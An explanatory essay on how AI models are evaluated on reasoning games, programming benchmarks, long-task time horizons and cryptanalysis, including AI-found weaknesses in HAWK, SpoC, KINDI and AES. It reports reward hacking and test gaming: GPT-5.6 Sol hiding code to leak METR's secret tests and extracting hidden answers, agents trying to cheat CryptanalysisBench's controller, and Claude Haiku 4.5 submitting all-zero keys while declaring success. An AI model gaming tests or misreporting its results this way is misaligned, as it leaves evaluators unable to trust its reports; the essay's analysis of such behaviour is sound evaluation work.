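ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using what it has learned.

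In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away its model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but its explanation fits the later results for Astra.

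| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping earlier work from one move to the next affected Astra's score much more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points, even with reasoning effort set to none. The adapter runs were also cheaper, because the model didn't have to rediscover the same rules.

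Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while its 99.9% shows what it can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

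Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' warning that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. Such optimisation wouldn't explain its score on the Standard harness, which isn't tailored to any one company's models. Brute force also seems a poor explanation, because with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

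Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The Decoder noted in July that Anthropic hadn't explained Claude Opus 5's jump, and suggested that targeted training data and reinforcement learning may have contributed. The same could be true of Astra. Such practice would make the scores less impressive by Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it wouldn't count as recall in the strict sense, because a model can't look up the rules of an unpublished game. Strict recall therefore explains the 2026 results poorly, even if the lower score is used.

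ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games' rules never involve chance and that each game has a definite goal. It also reports that Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, positions and planned moves in its notes. In a separate set-up where it could run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For one maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes the results from this set-up to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no code interpreter.

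## Language models tested on writing programs

Language models now write a lot of ordinary software by running their code and checking the results, as GPT-6 Astra did for the ARC-AGI-3 games. A programming score therefore usually measures the model and its tools together.

### A function that fails a test

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value when the numbers are in order. A model might first write this:

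```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The last line halves the length of the list, rounds down and returns the number at that position, counting from zero. For 3, 1, 2 it returns 2, which is right. For 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3, but the median of an even number of values lies halfway between the middle two, so the test expects 2.5. The harness runs the test and sends the model a message such as "expected 2.5, got 3". The model reads the message next to its own code and replaces the last line:

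```python
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

The function now treats lists of odd and even length differently, and both tests pass. It still crashes on an empty list, which neither test covers.

Imitation could explain most of the first draft. Medians appear in many tutorials, and a model trained on code will tend to continue a line as programmers usually do. Imitation could also explain why the model responds to an error with a correction, because public code comes with records of past bug fixes. But the interpreter produced the 3 in the error message by running this program. If the program is new, the message may be new too, and the model has to connect it with the line that caused it.

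A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so a system can also write many different drafts and keep those that pass, as Yellin described. This selection doesn't depend on imitation, and the system would discard even the most popular answer on the internet if it failed.

### Rewards for passing tests

Developers can use the same tests to train the model. In one common method, each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and that reward is compared with the average for the batch. If two of eight attempts at the median function pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The update makes each piece of text in the passing programs more likely and each piece in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and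 the model learns nothing from that batch.

The reward doesn't identify which line made a program work, so the update also reinforces any pointless lines in a passing program. This effect fades only because the same lines also appear in programs that fail. Even when the reward depends only on the final program, training can strengthen the use of error messages, since attempts that use them pass more often. This doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a repair, so it isn't the kind of imitation the original argument depends on.

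The reward depends only on what the tests check, so a model could earn it without fixing the median function. For example, it could add a line that returns 2.5 whenever the list is exactly 4, 1, 3, 2. That program would pass both tests and earn the same reward as the correct one.

### From list puzzles to programming contests

Early systems used neural networks for a much smaller part of the task. *DeepCoder* (2016) used one to speed up a conventional search through short programs. *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (2017) explains that DeepCoder's network predicts from the specification how likely each component of a small programming language is to appear in the solution.

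For example, a program might need to turn the input 5, −2, 8, −7 into −8, −28. The outputs are negative multiples of four in descending order, which suggests the components "keep the negatives", "multiply by 4", "sort" and "reverse". With 30 components, there are 810,000 sequences of four. If the network narrows the components to six likely ones, the search has only 1,296 sequences to try, and it can add less likely components later if it finds nothing.

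Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, wrote the whole program as text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested it on their HumanEval problems, a set of 164 Python tasks, each with a description and test cases (*A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, 2024). The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes every test.

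Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. It must have solved some tasks often and others almost never, because if every attempt had a 28.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would almost certainly solve every task. In the experiment, tests picked out the correct program from the 100, but a user without tests would have to find it by reading them.

DeepMind's AlphaCode had to choose which of its programs to submit itself. According to *Programming Is Hard* (2022), it trained on over 715 GB of public code and then on a collection of contest problems. For each new problem, it wrote a huge number of programs, kept those that passed the sample tests, ran them on further inputs, and grouped the ones that gave the same outputs. Submitting one program from each large group avoids wasting submissions on programs that look different but behave identically.

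*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) reports that AlphaCode's average ranking was within the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, in contests on the website Codeforces with over 5,000 human entrants. AlphaCode's developers looked for copying, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports no evidence that it reused important parts of earlier solutions.

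Three years later, OpenAI's reasoning system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the perfect score that Chollet and colleagues mention. The best human team solved 11. The organisers write new problems for the finals, so a system can't recall the solutions, although it may have practised on thousands of similar problems. Contest problems still suit a machine because the statement defines the task completely, the program is short, and software can check it.

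### Repairing real software

Professional programmers mostly change software that already exists. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned this work into a test by collecting 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, along with the changes that fixed them. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

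The grading uses two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else.

Many problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and published a cleaner set of 500, SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two percentages come from different sets of problems, but that difference can't explain most of the rise.

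By then progress had slowed to six points in half a year, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the problems. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer happened to choose, so a working solution with any other name failed. Another task came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three even though the description included only one.

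If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a model with no information about the hidden requirements could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already close to that. Flawed tests like these underestimate models' ability, and the last few points on the scale are a poor measure of programming skill.

### Answers in the training data

The same audit found a flaw that inflates models' scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` in Django, a tool for building websites. The description didn't explicitly ask for it, but GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

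OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing the approach along the way. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the correct fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from the task's identification number.

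This is the clearest evidence of recall in any of the programming tests, and it supports part of the argument about imitation. It doesn't show how much recall raised the models' scores. A model that can recite some fixes could still solve most problems without recalling the answers, and OpenAI didn't estimate what the scores would be without contamination. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

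OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%.

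The best model scored 80.3%, but the highest possible score would be 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. On that estimate, the model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is partly because some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers marked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code.

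Testing models on code that was never public can limit contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private software licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best system in September, Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 38.8%. The test had only ten tasks, so a single unusual one could move that figure by up to ten points. The gap between 38.8% and 80% is therefore weak evidence of how much recall raises public scores, particularly since the private tasks may be harder.

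### Newer tests and who ran them

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks, such as speeding up a database query, by typing commands into a computer's terminal. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with a human-written solution and tests. The best systems at the time scored below 65%.

These tasks also needed repairs. The instructions for the database task specified a query in the PostgreSQL dialect, but the tests were written for the Spark SQL dialect. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that after the team fixed such mistakes in version 2.1, at least one system could solve every task.

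Scores also depend on who runs the test. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) says that OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, but Anthropic got about 81% for the same model with a different harness. That gap is larger than the difference between many competing models. Vals AI, an outside company, ran every model itself and publishes the results in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Snorkel AI, which contributed tasks to the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard for the later versions.

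| Version | System | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | OpenAI, in R&D World |
| 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8% | Vals AI |
| 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | Vals AI |
| 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | Terminal-Bench |
| 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | Snorkel AI |
| 4.1 | Copilot Fusion | 71.2% | Snorkel AI |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by more than 50 points between versions 2.1 and 3.0 of Terminal-Bench because the new tasks were harder, so a percentage alone is a poor measure of how good a model is. Scores have risen since version 3.0 because of both newer models and changes to the test. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight of the 74 tasks and fixed 19 others.

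The team has also tried to stop agents from cheating. Before accepting a task, it has agents look for ways to pass without doing the work. The tests run in a separate environment, so an agent can't read or change them. But agents can use the internet, and the team removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

On another recent benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an article on Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2 that doesn't identify who ran the tests, so they deserve less weight than the results from Vals AI.

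### Most of the requirements, but seldom all

Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities built a test that comes closer to addressing Yellin's complaint that a program can't be almost right. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), a November news report in Arabic, describes how they searched 26,314 real programming sessions for cases where people had struggled with AI tools, such as when they had to rephrase a request several times or undo the tool's changes by hand. They turned these cases into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden requirements, about 8.5 per task.

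GPT-6 Astra came first out of ten models. It met 69.9% of the requirements on average, but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 met 66.1% on average, and all of them in 18.3% of tasks. Astra met every requirement in 17.9% of the tasks that called for coordinated changes across a whole project.

If Astra had an independent 69.9% chance of meeting each requirement, it would complete only about 5% of tasks. It did much better because its failures were concentrated in the harder tasks, but it still missed at least one requirement in about three-quarters of all tasks. The tasks came from cases that had already caused trouble, so the failure rate for ordinary requests should be lower.

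Astra's two figures are fair measures of different things, but both cover only requirements that someone wrote down and could check. The same limit applies to all of these benchmarks. A high score is good evidence that a system can carry out specified tasks of the kind tested, but much weaker evidence about work where nobody has decided what the program should do, or where faults appear only after months of use.

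### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can handle. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If that happens at two hours, the model has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The figure refers to human working time, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

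In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The rise is too large for the method alone to explain, but the individual values aren't very stable. A new set of tasks had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Few of METR's tasks are hard enough for the newest models, so small choices in the analysis increasingly affect the results. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

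GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty in June by cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

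| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A made-up example shows how the same attempts can give such different answers. Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and the model solves four out of ten honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time at 16 hours, so the curve crosses 50% at some shorter length. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, where there are no data to show how quickly it falls. Leaving out the cheating gives four out of six, or 67%, which also puts the crossing beyond the data and leaves fewer attempts to fit.

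Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. That seems the most sensible of the three ways to count it, because the test is meant to measure how well the model does the assigned work. But it may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

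The cheating is also some evidence against the view that these models only repeat familiar code. Extracting a hidden answer from a test environment takes some programming skill, though not the skill METR wanted to measure. Training that rewards passing tests could encourage such cheating, just as it would reward the median function with 2.5 written into it. METR's results don't establish whether that happened with Sol.

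### AlphaEvolve and answers nobody had

Contamination would not be a worry if a model found an answer that nobody knew. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, to look for such answers. The user describes a problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly and usually writes an evaluator, which runs any proposed program and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the search that follows to natural selection. Language models suggest changes to some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes.

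AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The school method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

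The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when the trick is repeated on grids of grids. For a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, five levels would need about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Whether that saves any time on a real computer depends on the additions and on how the data move through memory. Anyone can check the result by expanding the 48 products algebraically and seeing whether they combine into the right answer.

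AlphaEvolve's language models improved a numerical search program, which then found the 48 products. Their training text certainly covered numerical search, but if the best method known for this case used 49 multiplications, the text couldn't have contained the one with 48. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system that learns from patterns can't go beyond its examples.

Selection makes this possible even when most suggestions are poor. Suppose a discovery requires 15 improvements, and one suggestion in 100 provides the next improvement. The chance of getting all 15 right in a row is one in 10³⁰. If an evaluator recognises each improvement and the system builds on it, the system needs only about 1,500 suggestions. A defender of the argument about imitation can fairly say that much of this success is due to the evaluator. But the network still has to propose changes that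 are sometimes useful, and random edits to a program's text would nearly always break it.

The method doesn't seem to depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places.

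People still decide what counts as better, and this can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve on scientific problems. The experts spent many months working out goals and constraints that would lead it to valid solutions, and some of the constraints became clear only after they had seen early results.

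## Language models that analyse ciphers and devise attacks

A language model can attack a cipher without being trained on the cipher's output. It reads the specification or source code, looks for a weakness, writes a program to exploit it and tests the program. The networks that attacked Speck and learning with errors had to find statistical patterns in large sets of samples. A network trained that way can miss a flaw that is obvious from the design.

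Many schemes attach a tag to each message, a short code computed with the secret key, so that the receiver can tell if anyone has altered the message. Suppose a scheme works on blocks of eight characters and pads short blocks with zeros. "PAY 5" and "PAY 500" both become "PAY 5000" and get the same tag. An attacker who intercepts the first message can change it to the second, and the tag will still be correct. Someone reading the padding rule carefully could spot this, but if a network is trained on random messages and their tags, its training data might never include such a pair.

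### Testing models on real designs

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) turned this kind of work into 191 tasks. Most use real schemes that were entered in four NIST competitions but not selected. Practical attacks existed for 49 of the schemes. For the other 142, the researchers knew of no practical attacks except a few slow ones, so they tested each of these schemes both at full strength and in weakened versions.

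Each task is a security game between the agent and a separate program, the controller. The controller picks a secret key and answers only the requests that the game allows, such as "encrypt this message". The agent has the scheme's source code but no access to the controller's memory. It must submit an attack program, which the researchers then run against new secrets. In games where the answer is a guess between two options, the program must win at least 17 out of 20 rounds, which random guessing would do about once in 800 tries.

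The models had two hours per task and two attempts, and one success was enough.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical break | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
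| No known practical break, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models. The scores don't depend on opinion, because an attack program either wins or loses, but deciding whether a win exploited the design or only a bug in the code required judgement.

About 78% of each model's wins in the first row exploited the design. These attacks were already public, though, so the models may have recalled some of them. During two tasks, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code", so a solution that looks like fresh analysis may be recalled. But knowledge of the attack often wasn't enough. Giving an agent the paper that described the attack helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On one scheme, the agent followed the paper's computation-heavy method and missed one that needed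 much less computation, which it had found without the paper.

Most failures came later, when a model had identified the weakness but couldn't write a working program to exploit it in time. With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. One of the newly broken schemes was SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of NIST's contest before two mathematicians broke it. Mythos 5 needed 8.9 hours to carry out their attack. Among older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none, sometimes submitting a key of all zeros and declaring success.

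The scores for weakened schemes are less reliable. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to help weaken most of them, and it sometimes introduced a mistake that made the scheme trivial to break. Each model has eight or nine wins that came from such mistakes.

### SpoC, KINDI and twelve other schemes

Between them, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength in the two-hour runs. Only two of those attacks exploited a real flaw in the scheme's design.

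The first was SpoC, which encrypts a message and adds a tag. Its internal state initially contains the key and a nonce, a number that should be different for every message. SpoC repeatedly scrambles this state with a public procedure that anyone can run backwards, so its security depends on nobody seeing the whole state.

One version of SpoC skips the first scrambling step if there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that this exposes the key. The attacker requests one encryption of an empty message and one of a single block. Together, the outputs reveal the whole state after one scrambling step, which the attacker reverses to get the 128-bit key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of this attack. Previous public attacks worked only on versions with fewer steps, or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant.

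The second was KINDI, which lets two people agree on a secret key. One of them encrypts the material for the key and sends it to the other. An attacker can slightly alter the encrypted message, send it on and check whether the receiver still gets the same key. In a simplified example, the receiver's computer combines the message with the private key, gets 52 and rounds it to 50. If the attacker adds 1 or 2, the result is still 50. Adding 3 gives 55, which rounds to 60, so the attacker learns the hidden number was 52. Enough measurements like this reveal the private key.

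The usual defence is for the receiver to encrypt the result again and reject the message if it doesn't match. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time, and their submission to NIST included a proof that the omission was safe. The proof relied on the claim that only one encrypted message could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that this claim in the published proof was wrong, because slightly altered messages can lead to the same key, and it used this to recover the private key.

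The specifications of two other schemes omit something important. LIMA's doesn't require the receiver to reject unusual ways of writing a number, such as 007 for 7. In the game, the attacker may not ask for the decryption of one particular message, but can rewrite a number in it this way and ask for the altered message to be decrypted. All five models found this attack. The DAGS specification allows a programmer to use one hash function for three jobs that need to be kept separate, and doing so leaks information the designers meant to hide.

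The other ten wins exploited programming mistakes, so correcting the code would stop these attacks. In EMBLEM, for example, a faulty routine fills part of the public key with zeros, and Twister's code skips some of the message. The researchers had left such bugs in because fixing and rechecking every scheme's code would have taken too long. At full strength the designs mostly resisted attack, so bugs were often the only weakness a model could exploit in two hours. When the models found nothing, most spent the remaining time looking for ways to cheat the controller, although Opus 4.8 usually tested a real attack and then reported that it had failed.

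### An attack published after the training data ended

The researchers included the Korean signature scheme AIMer to test whether models could find an attack they hadn't read about. Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an efficient attack on AIM2, the function at AIMer's core, in May 2026. The models' reported training data ended in January 2026 or earlier.

AIM2 combines a secret with a public value called an initialization vector, or IV. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many IVs. Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the task is harder with fewer IVs.

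Biryukov's team had two methods. The simpler one, linearization, replaces each product of unknowns with a new unknown. An equation containing x, y and x × y is hard to combine with others, but replacing x × y with z makes it linear, and Gaussian elimination can solve a large enough set of such equations. Because this adds many unknowns, the attacker needs many more equations. This method took about 109 IVs and 23 minutes.

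The second method, the paper's main contribution, treats the whole secret as one unknown and eliminates everything else until a single polynomial equation remains. It takes under a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15 and about 33 hours with 11. The researchers tested six models, this time including Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | About 256 IVs | 150 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
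| GPT-5.5 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| GLM-5.2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Claude Mythos 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Every successful attack used some form of linearization. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, neither of which had read the paper, also combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out. This trick isn't in the paper, and it lowered the requirement to about 24 IVs, compared with 109 for the paper's simpler method, which also uses linearization.

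None of the models found the second method, even with 150 or more IVs, where it would have needed the least computation of any attack. Several tried to reduce the problem to a single polynomial, but used general-purpose tools that couldn't finish the calculation. Their failure with 11 IVs is weak evidence, because the published method takes 33 hours with that many and the models had two. Their failure with 15 is slightly stronger evidence.

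The results were also erratic. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 IVs but failed with 256, even though it should have been able to ignore the extra IVs and repeat the same attack. Success largely depended on whether the model wrote its own small equation solver or used a standard mathematics package, which ran out of memory or time. In one run, Opus 4.7 recalled textbook estimates of the resources needed to attack an earlier version of the cipher, which led it to abandon the approach that Opus 4.8 used successfully.

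### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic had meanwhile used a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, for longer research projects, and reported the results on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

One of them was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST and was in the third. It is based on lattices, regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key is a disguised description of a simple grid, and the private key undoes the disguise.

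A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that leaves it looking the same. Every lattice looks the same after a half turn, but some have other symmetries that are harder to find. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a suitable hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but they hadn't established whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one and used it to speed up the search for the key.

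The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for all three sizes of HAWK. The first row counts steps in the attack and the other two count basic logical operations.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

That is about 67 million times less work for the test version. The exponents fall by 28% to 41% at these sizes, less than the halving of HAWK's key strength that Anthropic describes. The two larger versions are still far too strong to break in practice.

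The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea too early, but another found a way to make it work and persuaded the first. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about organising notes and choosing software. The result was easy to check because the attack program recovers real keys for the test version.

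HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. When The Hacker News wrote about the attack, it wasn't clear whether they would change the scheme. An Ars Technica report reposted by fast-feed says that HAWK's developer withdrew it from the competition the day after Anthropic's announcement.

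### Seven rounds of AES

The second July result concerns AES-128, which has ten rounds. Attacks on seven rounds already existed, and Mythos Preview made one of them faster.

The earlier attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker calculates part of the cipher in advance and stores the results in a huge table, then works from the other end and looks for a match. At one stage, the attacker doesn't know one value and has to try all 256 possibilities, looking up each one in the table.

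Mythos Preview found a way to do a single lookup instead. Suppose someone adds the same unknown number to each item in the list 3, 8, 10. If the number is 4, the list becomes 7, 12, 14. The gaps between neighbours are 5 and 2 whatever the number is, so an attacker can look up the gaps without guessing the number. The model found a more complicated quantity that also stays the same for all 256 values, and called it a Möbius Bridge. Calculating it takes extra work, but the model found further savings, and Anthropic estimates that the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

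Nobody could carry out the attack, though, because the key's owner would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, that would take over a quadrillion years.

At first the model wrote that the problem was impossible and looked for easier ones. A researcher told it to try harder, asked it to attack seven rounds and later refused to let it switch to another cipher. None of the published prompts contains any cryptographic ideas. They are mostly demands for new, publishable research. The model found the main idea three days after getting the seven-round target and refined the attack over the following days. This work also cost about $100,000. So the ideas apparently came from the model, but it would have given up without a person pushing it.

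Checking the attack took much longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct, and the company also consulted academics.

Anthropic also described preliminary results, the most striking of which was Mythos Preview's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, or about a billion, and runs on a desktop computer. Anthropic hadn't yet worked out the attack's exact limits, but the program recovers randomly chosen keys, which makes the result much easier to trust than a calculation on paper.

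### How cryptographers judged the July results

The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed both attacks on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considered the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He was worried that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, since the model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. He called the AES attack a small increment over work from 2013. The new attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it to confirm that it is faster, and the gain might change once someone works out every detail.

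Green thinks public-key systems are more vulnerable to this kind of research than ciphers such as AES. A public-key system needs a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key, and people have found only a few such problems. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, so they have less structure to reason about. He also warns that models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones, so experts will spend more time checking results.

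Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, praised the work but thought the model's failure to find a stronger attack on AES was perhaps more significant than its success. Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who has a stake in the question because he helped design the hash function BLAKE3, is confident that language models won't break any established scheme. His reasons mainly concern ciphers and hash functions, which have little mathematical structure and have withstood thousands of hours of expert study. He adds that nearly all attacks on them are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored extensively.

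His argument is reasonable for AES but proves less than he claims. Experts had studied HAWK for two years, yet thorough use of familiar tools still weakened it. A similar oversight is less likely in AES, which has had far more attention than HAWK, but many other ciphers have had much less than AES. The attack on LEA, if confirmed, shows that familiar methods can still greatly improve attacks on a weakened cipher.

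### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers and said that unreleased Claude models had found the results in them. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM, the standard version of Kyber, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. This result is much narrower than the online rumours in late November that an AI company had broken widely used encryption, including RSA.

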